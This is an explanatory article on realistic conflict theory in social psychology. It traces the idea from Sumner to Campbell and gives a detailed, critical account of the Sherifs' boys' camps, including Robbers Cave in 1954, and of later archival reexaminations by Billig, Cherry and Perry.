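# Resource Competition and Group Hostility: Realistic Conflict Theory from Robbers Cave to Its Reexaminations

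## What realistic conflict theory claims

Realistic conflict theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that hostility between groups arises from real or perceived competition for goods that not all of them can have, such as land, water, jobs, political power or a trophy. Its best-known support comes from three summer camps for boys that the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carolyn Wood Sherif ran in the United States between 1949 and 1954. In the handbook chapter *Intergroup Relations*, Ellemers and Scheepers (2025) describe the theory as holding that groups become friendly or hostile depending on whether they can get what they value by cooperating or by competing. A person's in-group is the group he or she belongs to, and an out-group is any group he or she does not belong to.

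### From Sumner to Campbell

The idea behind realistic conflict theory predates its name. In 1906 the American sociologist William Graham Sumner described ethnocentrism, the habit of putting one's own group at the centre and rating all others by it, and attributed it to scarcity. According to Brewer's *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, Sumner argued that people facing scarce natural resources had to band together to compete with other groups for survival. War then produced both loyalty within the group and combativeness toward outsiders, as "common products of the same situation". On this reasoning, neither strong attachment to the in-group nor hostility to the out-group should appear without scarcity and conflict.

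Muzafer Sherif's interest in group hostility came from experience. He grew up in Turkey, where Greek soldiers once tried to kill him, and he later went to prison there for criticising Nazi Germany. Many psychologists of his day explained group hatred by causes within the individual, such as Freud's death instinct, pent-up frustration or an authoritarian upbringing. Sherif thought these could explain, at best, why one person hates more fiercely than his neighbours, but not why a whole group hates the same target. In *Motivation and Intergroup Aggression*, Sherif and Sherif borrowed an example from the psychologist Otto Klineberg. White Brazilians were on the whole much poorer than white Americans, yet nobody lynched black Brazilians, so private frustration could not by itself account for lynching. The Sherifs looked instead to the "functional relations" between groups, meaning how one group's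 pursuit of its goals helps or obstructs another's.

Before the theory had its name, Sherif complained in *Light From Psychology on Intercultural Relations* that psychologists lacked a "realistic perspective" on economic, political and military events. The American psychologist Donald Campbell named the theory in 1965 and gave its central hypothesis, that "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". Tajfel and Turner (1979), who quote this hypothesis in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, call it "deceptively simple".

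Campbell then worked with the anthropologist Robert LeVine to compare ethnocentrism across cultures. Their book *Ethnocentrism* (1972) turned the hypothesis into a set of propositions about threat. A real threat from another group makes people hostile to its source, draws the in-group together, hardens its boundaries and leads it to punish defectors. In a draft chapter, LeVine and Campbell (1970, *Ethnocentrism and Intergroup Relations*) asked of every theory they examined which in-groups will be most hostile to their neighbours, which out-groups a given in-group will dislike most, and what the stereotypes will contain. On the second question, realistic conflict theory predicts that an in-group will most dislike the out-group that competes hardest with it, which will often be a neighbour.

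Other theories answer differently, and the same chapter contains a case that is awkward for realistic conflict theory. LeVine and Campbell reanalysed a 1961 survey from Kenya, with a hundred interviews in each of twelve tribal areas. On their index of net liking, out-groups similar in language and custom scored 23 on average, moderately similar ones −1 and dissimilar ones −10. Once they allowed for similarity, nearness made no clear difference. They warned that party alliances at the time had influenced the answers, and nobody had measured how much any two groups competed, so the result does not refute Campbell's hypothesis. But it means that dislike between groups can follow cultural difference as well as rivalry, and a test of the theory has to separate the two.

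### How competition turns into hostility

The Sherifs' account begins with how a group forms, before any conflict. People who share a motive work together toward goals that require all of them, and over time they settle into ranks, roles and rules. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961), the report on the third camp, defines a group as a unit whose members have fairly definite status and role relations and hold norms for matters of consequence to the group. By this definition, passengers on a railway platform are not a group. A norm is the conduct that members expect of one another, with limits beyond which they punish.

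When two such groups meet and one can get what it wants only if the other does not, each side's setbacks come, or seem to come, from the other. A group that blames its troubles on the weather, or on whoever set up the contest, has no particular reason to hate its rival. In planning the 1954 camp, Sherif and colleagues called for frustrations that each group would attribute to the other group and not to the staff, and they wanted these arranged so carefully that the boys could not detect the staff's involvement even by comparing notes.

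Members' blame then develops into a shared negative view of the out-group. They start to use unfavourable labels for it, the labels become standard, and the group keeps the out-group at a fixed social distance. Sherif and colleagues predicted attitudes "verging on enmity", even in boys with no unusual frustration in their past. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif found everyday parallels in street gangs, which treat a rival's appearance on their blocks as a violation of rights, and in strikes, where strikers count anyone who is not for them as against them. Once the negative view becomes a norm, it can outlast the quarrel that produced it. Children adopt it as they become members, without any bad experience of their own.

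Solidarity inside each group rises at the same time. Members glorify their own side and encourage one another more, and the ranking within the group may shift, sometimes enough to change the leader. Members do not extend this warmth to outsiders. Sherif cited the statistician L. F. Richardson's count of wars between 1850 and 1941, in which Great Britain came first with twenty, against nine for Japan and eight for Germany. Sherif attributed Britain's total to the demands of a far-flung empire rather than to British domestic life. The tally is weak evidence for that explanation, but it is some evidence against the idea that a group that is democratic at home will be peaceful abroad.

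The sequence depends on four conditions. The Sherifs never set them out as a list, but their designs and arguments take them for granted:

- The groups have firm boundaries. Tajfel and Turner remark that a boy in the camps could hardly have changed sides, even when he had friends across the line. People who can simply move to the better-placed group have less reason to fight it.
- The members see the competition as zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is the other side's loss.
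- They blame the out-group for what they lose or fail to get.
- Their norms and leaders approve of hostile acts, or at least tolerate them. Where a community forbids lynching and punishes it, Sherif and Sherif argued, the mere thought of joining in one appals people, however frustrated they are.

Leaders have limited freedom to change relations between groups. Sherif warned that a leader who gets too far out of step with his followers in dealing with the out-group will lose them.

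### Two villages and ten units of water

Suppose two villages, North and South, share a spring that yields 10 units of water a day, and each needs 6 to water all its fields. Together they need 12, so at least one must go short. If North takes 6, South gets 4. If they split the water evenly, each lacks 1. Every unit North gains is a unit South loses. Campbell's hypothesis applies directly, and we should expect hostility between the villages, provided that the villagers blame each other for the dry fields.

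Now suppose that a channel from a second spring would raise the supply to 16 units, but digging it takes the labour of both villages. An even split would give each village 8 units, which is 3 more than before and 2 more than it needs. The channel is what Sherif called a superordinate goal, one that both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. Since each village starts with 5 units, both gain only if North's share of the 16 is between 5 and 11. If North insists on 12, South gets 4, which is less than it had, and has no reason to dig. Once the channel is running, dividing the 16 units is zero-sum again. The villages keep cooperating only while the channel still requires both of them, for repairs for example, or while both accept the split.

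People act on what they believe about the water, so if South is convinced that North draws 8 units at night when the true figure is 5, South will feel robbed. BCcampus' *Realistic Group Conflict Theory* summarises a 1998 study in which Ellemers and Bos asked 152 native Dutch shopkeepers what share of local businesses belonged to immigrants. The average guess was about 40%, but the true share was 13%. The immigrants were also less likely to report a profit (19%, against 53% of the Dutch). The textbook treats this as a correction to a theory about actual threat, since the shopkeepers felt threatened by rivals who posed no real threat.

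That goes a little far. A rival with 13% of the shops is still a competitor, though a small one, and the correlation between feeling that one's group was under threat and disliking immigrant shopkeepers was weak (0.24, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The Sherifs' hypothesis also already concerned an out-group "perceived to be in their way", so it didn't need the correction.

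The villages also illustrate the difference between taking a resource and enmity, which is hostile feeling together with a wish to see the other group harmed. If North takes 7 units because its crops need them and leaves South with 3, it has taken water but may bear South no ill will. North would show enmity if it were willing to accept 4 units, one fewer than its even share, so long as South got only 2. Four units would then go to waste, and North would have given up one unit to see South suffer. The theory is about enmity, since we hardly need a theory to predict that two parties who want the same water will both try to take it.

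Even killing does not prove enmity. In the wartime surveys that Sherif and Sherif cite, 2% of American soldiers said they fought out of anger, revenge or "fighting spirit", while most gave reasons such as getting the job done or not letting their outfit down. Soldiers may play down their hatred in surveys, but these answers are still a reason not to infer hatred from killing alone.

### Sufficiency, necessity, scarcity and repair

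Realistic conflict theory, as usually stated, combines four claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. The sufficiency claim is that competition between groups is enough to make them hostile. Sherif and Sherif clearly held this view. They called conflict between the goals of groups "the sufficient condition" for aggressive tendencies toward another group, though they added that a member takes up his group's cause to the extent that the group has stable ties and binding standards. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, go further, holding that competition for limited and valued resources can produce prejudice "in and of itself". This fits poorly with their own report that in the 1953 camp, boys who had made friends before the staff divided them competed in a spirit of sportsmanship. Tajfel and Turner more cautiously say that conflict of interest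 will "often" be sufficient.

Groups that meet all four conditions, compete in earnest and stay on good terms would count against the sufficiency claim. A defender can always reply that a condition was missing, for instance because the boundary between the groups was soft or nobody blamed the other side. That reply is fair if somebody checked the condition separately. If the only evidence that it was missing is the lack of hostility, no result could count against the claim.

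The necessity claim is that without competition there would be no bias against the out-group. Sumner's reasoning leads to this claim, and Brewer finds similar ideas in Sherif, but the texts suggest that Sherif did not assert it, at least in this form. Sherif and colleagues rejected every theory that makes one factor "sovereign", and they listed direct economic gain among the single causes that others had proposed. They wrote that the most important factor varies with circumstances. In settled times it may be a group's existing prejudices, but in a crisis another factor becomes dominant.

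They do seem to have held a weaker version. The same chapter describes hostile stereotypes as arising from functional relations between groups and persisting after those relations end. On this reading, a person can be prejudiced without competing with anyone, but the prejudice arose from a relation at some point in the group's history. Bias between groups with no history would contradict even this version, and Tajfel reported such bias in laboratory groups he had formed on trivial grounds.

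The scarcity claim is that a shortage of material goods raises conflict between groups. It differs from the sufficiency claim because goals can clash without such a shortage. Two villages with plenty of water may still fight over which is more important, and Tajfel and Turner note that the theory counts prestige as a scarce resource alongside wealth and power. Jay Jackson, reviewing the theory's literature in 1993, also included social status, along with money, political power and military protection. He tied the length and severity of a conflict to how much the groups value the resource and how scarce they think it is.

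The Sherifs rejected the scarcity claim for food and land. Sherif and Sherif wrote that human aggression does not vary with food shortages as it does in lower species, and that the most violent acts seem to come from people with more food and more space. They supported this by broadly contrasting foraging bands, which they thought fought little, with modern states, which fight on an enormous scale. This is weak evidence, because states differ from bands in many ways other than food supply. A proper test would follow the same groups as their supplies rise and fall. If fighting does not increase when harvests fail, or increases in years of plenty, that would be evidence against the scarcity claim, but the sufficiency claim could still be true.

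Sherif claimed that superordinate goals, which both groups want but neither can reach alone, reduce hostility, and that contact alone does not. He argued that hostile groups who merely meet trade accusations, and that their members ignore favourable information about the out-group or reinterpret it to fit what they already believe. In his view, a common enemy does unite groups, but it also prepares a larger conflict. When groups share a superordinate goal, contact and favourable information can reduce hostility, and leaders can make concessions without looking like traitors. Sherif expected this effect to build up over a series of joint tasks rather than come from a single one. Groups that stayed hostile through repeated, successful joint work would be evidence against the first claim, and hostility that faded through ordinary friendly contact, with no shared task, would be evidence against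 the second.

### Groups of unequal power

In its original form, the theory described rivals of roughly equal standing, but most real groups are unequal. Suppose that two villages, North and South, share a water supply, and that North controls the sluice and has always given South 2 units out of 10. South has good material reason to resent this, and a simple application of the theory would imply that South, the poorer village, is the more hostile one.

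Tajfel and Turner pointed out that decades of research had often found members of subordinate groups, among them black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Maori, disparaging their own group and thinking well of the dominant one rather than showing hostility toward it. Within about a decade, the same groups were beginning to voice pride and press claims. Their deprivation had not suddenly grown, and by some measures it had shrunk, so a new shortage could not explain the change. Tajfel and Turner concluded that inequality breeds antagonism once the subordinate group stops accepting its low standing as deserved.

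The psychologist John Duckitt added a second kind of conflict to the theory, the domination of one group by another, alongside competition between equals. Under stable oppression, the subordinate group adopts the dominant group's view of the situation, sometimes even its deeper values, and avoids open conflict. Under unstable oppression, it rejects its lower status and comes to see the dominant group as an oppressor. The dominant group then responds with hostility if its members think the challenge is unjustified, but gives ground if they think it is justified, as partly happened with the American civil rights movement of the 1960s.

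The extension also fits the Sherifs' observation that prejudice and violence often run from the powerful toward the weak. But it makes both quiet and revolt compatible with the same unequal division of water, so testing it requires finding out what South thinks of the division before South responds. If villages that regard the 2 units as fair were as hostile as those that regard them as theft, Duckitt's distinction would not help explain hostility.

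## The three summer camps as the Sherifs reported them

The Sherifs wanted rivals of equal standing, so they made the groups themselves. With their colleagues, they ran three camps for boys of eleven and twelve, at Happy Valley Camp in Winsted, Connecticut, in 1949; Camp Talualac in Middle Grove, New York, in 1953; and Camp Tom Hale in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The boys chose their own group names, which according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* were the Red Devils and Bulldogs in 1949, the Panthers and Pythons in 1953, and the Eagles and Rattlers in 1954. The 1961 report by Sherif and colleagues recounts the 1954 camp day by day but only outlines the earlier two.

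### Two designs

The camps of 1949 and 1953 opened with a few days in which all the boys mixed and made friends as they liked. The staff then divided them into two groups matched for athletic ability and other skills. They deliberately separated friends to rule out the possibility that existing friendships produced the boys' loyalty to their groups. In both camps, Sherif and colleagues report, the boys' friendship choices shifted away from their first friends and toward their new groups.

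In 1949 the staff then set the groups against each other, and "pig", "bums" and "cheaters" became the boys' standard names for the other group. To calm the boys afterwards, the staff united them against a common enemy. This worked, but the Sherifs did not use the method again.

The 1953 camp had four planned stages: friendship, group formation, friction and reconciliation. The staff ended it during the friction stage because the boys blamed the camp's administration, rather than each other, for their troubles. By then the staff had completed one measurement, in which boys threw handballs at a target that gave little sign of the true score and the others judged each throw. They rated high-ranking boys' throws as better than low-ranking boys' throws. Only the 1954 camp ran from group formation through hostility to reconciliation, so that one summer supplies all the Sherifs' camp evidence for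 their claim that superordinate goals reduce hostility and contact alone does not.

At Robbers Cave in 1954, the Sherifs dropped the friendship stage they had used in 1949 and 1953, when boys made friends and were then split into different groups. Instead, the staff formed the two groups before the camp began, using school records, teachers' opinions and interviews in the boys' homes, and brought each group to the park separately.

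Researchers found the boys by visiting about two dozen public schools in Oklahoma City, where they watched fifth-graders at recess and read their records, according to The Pickup's *Let's Remember the Time OU Psychologists Turned Robbers Cave State Park Into Lord of the Flies*. They chose 22 boys, eleven for each group. All were about eleven years old, white, Protestant and middle class, and lived with both parents. None had failed at school or had a record of bad behaviour, and none of them knew each other before the camp. Sherif and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to blame the later hostility on broken homes, personal failure or differences of religion. The selection also means that the results come from a very narrow range of boys. The organisers planned to charge parents no more than 25 dollars, which would allow them to ask parents not to visit.

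The researchers posed as camp staff. One participant observer, whom the boys knew as a senior counsellor, stayed with each group for at least twelve hours a day and wrote notes out of the boys' sight. Sherif and colleagues reported 492 hours of observation in total. The staff also took 1,200 photographs and hid a tape recorder at some points, although the first report, in 1954, did not use the tapes.

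Before the camp opened, the Sherifs sent a written plan with numbered hypotheses to staff and to colleagues around the country. This counts in the study's favour because nobody could fit the predictions to the results afterwards.

### A week apart

The first group arrived on 19 June and the second on 20 June, while the first was away on a cookout. For a week the staff staggered meals and activities so the groups would not meet. They gave each group jobs that no boy could do alone. The boys carried a canoe overland, pitched tents, built a rope bridge and cooked supper from hamburger meat and other food supplied in bulk. When they asked for a canteen, the staff let them choose only eight items, so they would have to agree on a list.

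Each group developed ranks and customs. The future Rattlers prided themselves on toughness. Injured boys did not complain, and cursing became normal. The future Eagles took to swimming naked and adopted a song. On the second day they tried out their rope bridge. When a boy named Cutler (all the names in the report are invented) stepped onto it, somebody predicted that he would not get far. The others were astonished when he crossed it after higher-ranking boys had fallen in. They had already begun to expect less from boys of lower rank.

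On the last day of this stage, two homesick boys from the Eagles' side went home, which left nine Eagles facing eleven Rattlers.

The first signs of hostility came before any contest. The Rattlers were upset to find paper cups at their swimming place and resented the "outsiders" they assumed had been there, although the cups were probably their own. When the staff let them wander within earshot of the other group on the ball field, they wanted to run the strangers off and challenge them. One of the Eagles heard boys he had not seen and used a racial slur for them. The Eagles chose their name only after asking whether the other group had one.

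These incidents do not fit a simple version of the theory well, since the groups were not yet competing for anything. But the boys had been asking for a baseball game against another team since the bus ride, so they already thought of any other group as an opponent. Sherif and colleagues say that the camp worked within the habits of a society that prizes competition. The week might have ended differently in a place where people do not immediately think of a ball game when they meet strangers.

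### The tournament

The staff then announced a tournament. At breakfast they displayed a trophy, medals and eleven four-bladed knives. The winning group would take the trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a knife. No boy could win a knife on his own, and the losing group would get none, so the competition was zero-sum.

The boys could check the results of ten contests: three baseball games, three tugs-of-war, three rounds of tent-pitching and a game of touch football. The staff alone judged five more: three cabin inspections, the skits and songs, and a treasure hunt. Sherif and colleagues say they included these five events so they could "juggle points" and keep both groups hoping to win. They adjusted the points in favour of the Eagles, who had lost the first baseball game and the first tug-of-war. At meals, with both groups present, the staff raised the scores on two painted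 thermometers with some ceremony. The totals stayed close until the last day.

The treasure hunt decided the tournament. Each group followed a trail in its own part of the camp, and the staff laid out the routes so that the Eagles would win. They announced times of 8 minutes 38 seconds for the Eagles and 10 minutes 15 seconds for the Rattlers. With two boys already gone, the staff feared that a defeat would break up the Eagles and make the group's new leader, Mason, want to go home, which would have ruined the reconciliation stage.

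The staff deliberately kept the contest close. This does not invalidate the basic test, because the boys believed the contest was real, but it limits how far the result applies to ordinary contests, in which one side often pulls far ahead and the other loses interest.

Hostility grew in steps. On the day before the first game, an Eagle named Myers said that "maybe we could make friends with those guys". Just before the game, he called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt". The Rattlers won and gave the losers three cheers. That evening the Eagles also lost the tug-of-war. Walking back, they saw the Rattlers' flag on the ball field, tried to tear it up, then burned it and hung up the scorched remains.

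After the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, the staff hardly needed the frustrations they had planned and only had to time the groups' arrivals. The next morning they sent the Rattlers to the field first so that they would find the burnt flag. The Rattlers seized and burned the Eagles' flag, the Eagles tore up a second Rattler flag, and the staff had to stop the fights. In the 1961 account, an Eagle found the matches for the first burning. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, staff supplied the matches for flag burning.

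The Eagles won that day's baseball game, and the second tug-of-war ended in a tie after the Eagles sat down and dug in their feet. The Rattlers thought this unfair. At 10:30 that night, with darkened faces, they raided the Eagles' cabin, turned over beds and took a pair of Mason's jeans, which they painted orange and carried as a flag. The Eagles wanted to hit back at once, but the staff stopped them when they mentioned rocks. The next morning the Eagles, carrying sticks and bats, wrecked the Rattlers' cabin, then filled socks with rocks in case of a counter-attack. The Rattlers were about to go after them when their counsellor suggested that the Eagles might have planned the raid to make the Rattlers fail the cabin inspection. The Rattlers went back to clean up, but they now had a hostile explanation of the Eagles' motives from an adult they trusted.

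After losing the tournament, the Rattlers raided the Eagles again, took their prize knives and medals, and offered to return them if the Eagles would get down on their bellies and crawl. The Rattlers were willing to give up the prizes to humiliate the Eagles, which is close to enmity. Fist fights broke out, and the staff pulled the groups apart.

Boys who had no quarrel of their own joined in. The loudest Rattler at the first game was Everett, who was not playing. Another non-player, Harrison, began shouting insults at the Eagles before he had spoken to any of them. This fits the Sherifs' view of hostility as a group norm. The leaders' control over raids also fits that view. Low-ranking boys often proposed attacks, but neither group carried one out unless its leader approved. Mason became the Eagles' leader because of his part in the tournament. Craig, who had led them before it, walked away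 from the first tug-of-war when his side was losing, pretended to be asleep during a raid, and fell to the middle of the group.

Conflict drew each group together, as predicted, but with exceptions. After some defeats the boys turned on each other first. When the Rattlers lost their second baseball game, two of them wrote letters asking to go home, and their leader, Mills, had to joke them out of it.

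The design had a weakness that better scoring would not have fixed. Sherif and colleagues moved on to reconciliation only after an "unmistakable state of friction" appeared. A camp where competition failed to make the boys hostile would therefore never have reached the third stage, and the 1953 camp, where the boys blamed the staff, did not reach it. The 1954 results show competition producing hostility partly because the staff would not have continued without it.

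### Measuring the hostility

The staff waited a day after the last raid before taking three kinds of measurements, so that the results would not reflect a passing mood. Each kind has its own problem.

The friendship choices came from informal interviews in which each boy named his friends from the whole camp. The Rattlers gave 73 of 78 choices (93.6%) to other Rattlers, and the Eagles gave 62 of 67 (92.5%) to other Eagles. Sherif and colleagues say the question pushed boys somewhat toward naming members of the out-group, so the true preference was, if anything, stronger. But two groups that had lived apart on friendly terms might well have given similar figures, since each boy had spent two weeks eating, sleeping and swimming with his own group and had met the others mainly at contests. The staff collected no friendship choices before the tournament for comparison.

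In the stereotype ratings, the boys wrote down whether all, most, some, a few or none of a group were brave, tough, friendly, sneaky, smart alecks or stinkers. The scale came from R. Avigdor's 1951 doctoral study of paired clubs of ten-year-old girls. Clubs that worked together on a play to earn money for club jackets rated each other favourably, while clubs that quarrelled over the play rated each other unfavourably. At Robbers Cave, 53% of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles were unfavourable, as were 76.9% of the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers. The Rattlers' ratings of their own group were 100% favourable, and the Eagles' were 94.3% favourable.

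The boys had used all six adjectives during the conflict, and the researchers picked these from a longer list because they expected them to separate the groups clearly. That makes the gap larger than randomly chosen adjectives would have. The day's wait also achieved less than the Sherifs intended, because the boys gathered for the ratings about half an hour after a session that had ended with both groups yelling insults.

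In the bean test, the boys had one minute to pick up beans and push them, one at a time, through a half-inch opening into a bag, and the winning group would receive five dollars. An experimenter then projected each boy's supposed collection on a screen for five seconds while he stood up, and everyone wrote down an estimate of the number of beans. The experimenter showed the same 35 beans each time, slightly rearranged. On average, the Rattlers estimated 38.4 beans for a Rattler and 34.7 for an Eagle, while the Eagles estimated 46.8 for an Eagle and 39.6 for a Rattler.

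Both groups clearly favoured their own side, and differences in skill cannot explain this because every haul was identical. The researchers had also predicted that the boys would underestimate the out-group. The Rattlers underestimated the Eagles by about a third of a bean, but the Eagles overestimated the Rattlers by more than the Rattlers overestimated themselves. The test is therefore good evidence that the boys overestimated their own group's performance, but poor evidence that they underestimated the other group's.

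The tied tug-of-war provided an unplanned measurement. The next morning, the observers asked each boy privately how long the contest had lasted after both sides sat down. It had lasted 48 minutes. The Eagles, who had nearly won, gave a median estimate of 30 minutes, and the Rattlers, who had nearly lost, gave a median of an hour. Every Eagle's estimate was lower than every Rattler's. When the observers then questioned the boys as groups, the Eagles all agreed on 45 minutes, a figure that only Mason and one other boy had given privately.

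### Seven meetings without a shared task

The Sherifs wanted to know whether contact alone would improve relations. The staff brought the groups together seven times, for 15 minutes to about an hour, and left the boys to themselves each time. The first two meetings were the bean estimates and the stereotype ratings. The groups then shared a supper, a showing of two short films, a breakfast, a session with firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and a lunch.

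None of the contact situations helped. The boys nearly always sat or stood with their own group, even after the staff rearranged the tables to break their habits. One Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand and dropped his, and most of the others did the same. Whenever the Rattlers went through a door first, the Eagles said "Ladies first". One Eagle sat down at the Rattlers' table while no Rattlers were there, but when a friend warned him that he would get dirty, he got up and brushed off his clothes. The supper ended with both sides throwing paper and leftovers. At the lunch, they threw mashed potatoes and rolls for eight to ten minutes, stopped for cake and ice cream, and then started throwing food again. Both observers concluded that contact was not enough.

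The seven meetings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They all took place between one morning and lunch the next day, within three days of the last raid. No adult asked the boys to behave, and the staff stood back except when an observer ended the first food fight by telling the Eagles to leave. Two days after the supper, when the boys had shared one joint task, the camp cook told them at breakfast that throwing food made so much cleaning that she could not cook such good meals if it went on. They stopped, and an Eagle reminded the others of the rule. The seven meetings show that brief, unsupervised contact does nothing for groups that have just been fighting, but they leave open whether a week of contact, or contact in which an adult has asked for decent manners, would help.

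### Water, a film and a truck

On the afternoon of the Fourth of July, a few hours after the last food fight, the staff introduced the first superordinate goal. They had closed the valve on the camp's water tank, piled two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that the supply had failed, that nobody knew why, and that the search would need about 25 people. They added that vandals had tampered with the system before, so that the boys would not blame the staff.

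Boys from both groups volunteered, and the staff sent them out in separate parties to search different stretches of the line. The parties were thirsty by the time they met at the tank. They found it about three-quarters full and discovered the sacking. For 45 minutes they took turns trying to pull it out with each other's knives while everyone offered advice. When it would not come out, a Rattler suggested letting the Eagles' counsellor, whom he had often denounced, try. The counsellor finished removing it with wrenches. The Rattlers, who still had some water in their canteens, let the Eagles drink first. At supper that evening, the two groups threw food at each other again.

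The next day the staff offered to obtain a film, which they had already brought to camp. They said that it would cost 15 dollars and that the camp could not pay all of it. After several proposals, including one from a Rattler that the Eagles pay the full amount, the boys agreed on 3.50 dollars from each group. With eleven Rattlers and nine Eagles, this came to 31 cents a head for the Rattlers and 39 cents for the Eagles. Nobody objected that this was unfair to individual Eagles, which suggests that the boys still thought of themselves as two parties to a bargain. They watched *Treasure Island* mostly in separate blocks of seats.

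The next day, the groups agreed to take turns entering the mess hall first. The day after that, the staff drove them in two trucks to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away. Without telling the boys, the staff had mixed up the tent parts and arranged for one truck to stall. It stalled when a driver set off to fetch lunch, and the boys had to pull it with the rope from the tug-of-war. On the first pull, nearly all the Eagles took one end of the doubled rope and the Rattlers the other. On the second pull they mixed, and when the engine caught, a Rattler shouted that they had won the tug-of-war against the truck. The leading Eagles argued for cooking separately, but the meat came as one eight-pound piece, and the groups began preparing lunch together before the debate was over. When a truck stalled again before supper, the boys pulled it without sorting themselves into groups.

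The next morning the staff announced that the Eagles' truck was unfit for a trip to the Arkansas border. A Rattler first proposed that the Rattlers go alone, but Mills persuaded everyone to ride in one truck. On the road they laughed about the raids and sang both groups' songs in turn. Mason stayed friendly with individual Rattlers but wanted the Eagles to do things by themselves, and the other Eagles followed him less and less.

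The boys' rivalry bears on the scarcity claim because they fought over a trophy, medals and knives, none of which they needed, and had plenty to eat throughout. Thirst, the closest they came to real need in the three weeks, brought them together. The groups competed for food only after they had become hostile. On the last day of the tournament, Mason told the Eagles to take all they could at lunch to leave little for the Rattlers.

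During the water failure, however, the tank held enough for everyone, so one boy's drink took nothing from another. Had the staff left the groups one canteen to share, the result might have been quite different. The episode therefore counts against the idea that any unmet need sets groups at odds, but it does not test what happens when groups must divide a supply too small for both. The talk of vandals also complicates the result, because it gave the boys an outside party to blame, and the Sherifs had meant to do without a common enemy.

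### The figures at the end

On the last day the staff repeated the friendship interviews and the ratings. The percentages below, as reported by Sherif and colleagues, compare the end of the conflict stage with the end of the camp.

| Measure | Rattlers, after conflict | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after conflict | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices given to the out-group | 6.4 | 36.4 | 7.5 | 23.2 |
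| Dislikes aimed at the out-group | 75 | 15 | 95 | 47.1 |
| Unfavourable ratings of the out-group | 53 | 4.5 | 76.9 | 22.6 |
| Favourable ratings of the out-group | 34.9 | 86.3 | 15.4 | 68 |

The Eagles' printed counts, 41 choices for Eagles and 15 for Rattlers, give 26.8% for the Rattlers, not the printed 23.2%, so either the counts or the percentage is wrong. The difference is small and doesn't change anything of substance.

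The change was large, especially in the ratings, but the boys still favored their own group when choosing friends. Twenty boys remained, so each had nineteen others to choose from. If the Eagles had ignored group lines, about 58% of their choices would have gone to the eleven Rattlers, but the actual share was less than half that. The Rattlers gave 36.4% of their choices to Eagles, compared with an expected 47%. By the end, however, most of the Rattlers' dislikes went to fellow Rattlers.

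It is harder to say what caused the change. The camp had no control pair of groups that went through the same tournament and then spent the same days together without the stalled trucks and the blocked tap. Between the two sets of measurements, the boys also had six days without competition for prizes and a trip to another state that they had all wanted. The joint tasks are a plausible cause, since the observers saw the boys mix freely straight after the work on the tap and after the first truck started. But hostility may also have faded because the tournament was over. The staff had also planned to repeat the bean test but left it out for fear of cluttering the final days.

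The sample is also smaller than it appears in the tables. Sherif and colleagues report that the change in ratings would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but their test treats every rating as independent. Each boy gave up to six ratings, and the boys in a group influenced one another, as when the Eagles all came round to Mason's figure of 45 minutes. Statistically, Robbers Cave is a study of two groups, and since each group's behaviour depended on the other's, it is closer to a single case.

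The strongest sign that the boys' attitudes had changed may be a purchase the staff did not arrange. The boys had asked to go home on one bus. At a refreshment stop, the Rattlers still had the five dollars they had won in the bean contest, and Mills suggested spending it on malted milks for all twenty boys. Several Rattlers told the observers they knew the money would have bought everything they wanted for themselves, and they were glad they had shared it.

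## What the archives and the former campers revealed

The Sherifs and their colleagues wrote the published record of the camps, and for a long time readers had little to check it against. The first critics worked from what was in print. In 1976 the British social psychologist Michael Billig argued that each camp had held three groups rather than two, the third being the staff. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) identifies this third group as Sherif and the participant observers who posed as senior counsellors. The junior counsellors, undergraduates who slept in the cabins and took the boys swimming, had no part in the research.

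The staff were also the most powerful of the three groups. They picked the boys, divided them into teams, supplied the prizes and kept the score. They also needed the teams to fight, because otherwise there would have been no conflict to reconcile. Billig was in effect asking the Sherifs to apply their theory to their own group.

In 1995 the psychologist Frances Cherry went back to Sherif's footnotes to find out why the 1953 camp had ended early. Jennifer Bazar, assistant director at the National Museum of Psychology, which now houses the camps' letters, flags and field notes, recounts in Behavioral Scientist what Cherry found. Sherif at first admitted that he had cut the camp short because the boys had discovered the experiment. In later accounts he cited "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment" by the researchers, without mentioning the boys' discovery.

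The Australian psychologist and writer Gina Perry had more evidence to work with. The Sherifs' camp records had recently reached the archives at the University of Akron, in Ohio, and in May 2010 she spent three days interviewing O. J. Harvey, the graduate student who organised the 1954 camp. She later traced more than ten of the former campers and published her book *The Lost Boys* in 2018.

Perry (2018) explains in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* that most of the observers' notes no longer include the boys' names, so she sometimes had to infer which boy an observer meant. She also added some dialogue, gestures and feelings, basing them as closely as she could on interviews and records. The former campers' memories were often hazy, and she spoke only to those she could find who were willing to talk. The information she takes from documents or from Harvey therefore deserves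 more weight than the scenes she reconstructs.

### Middle Grove, 1953

Sherif put far more money and staff into the second camp than into the third. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and Marvin Sussman, an assistant professor at Union College in Schenectady, New York, spent months finding a site, equipment, staff and boys. According to Perry's doctoral thesis, *Dirty mirror or focal lens* (2016), Sussman asked local ministers to recommend Protestant boys of about ten who were "group minded" and came from unbroken homes. The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland warned that staff so invested in the result might be biased toward it, a worry that the 1949 camp had increased. Sherif responded by appointing Herbert Kelman, a young psychologist whose candour he respected, as the study's "scientific conscience".

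On 23 July 1953 a bus collected 24 boys outside Schenectady's public library. Perry gave a full account of what followed in The Art of Manliness interview *The Untold Story Behind the Famous Robbers Cave Experiment*. While the boys mixed, the staff noted who was making friends. After the second day they split the friends between two teams, the Panthers and the Pythons, and put the teams in tents on different sides of the site. The tournament, with a trophy and knives as prizes, had the same format as the later one at Robbers Cave.

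The teams grew hostile during games. But when a baseball game ended, the boys gave three cheers for the losers and made a point of shaking hands. Perry found that after one winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, its senior counsellor called the boys "soft".

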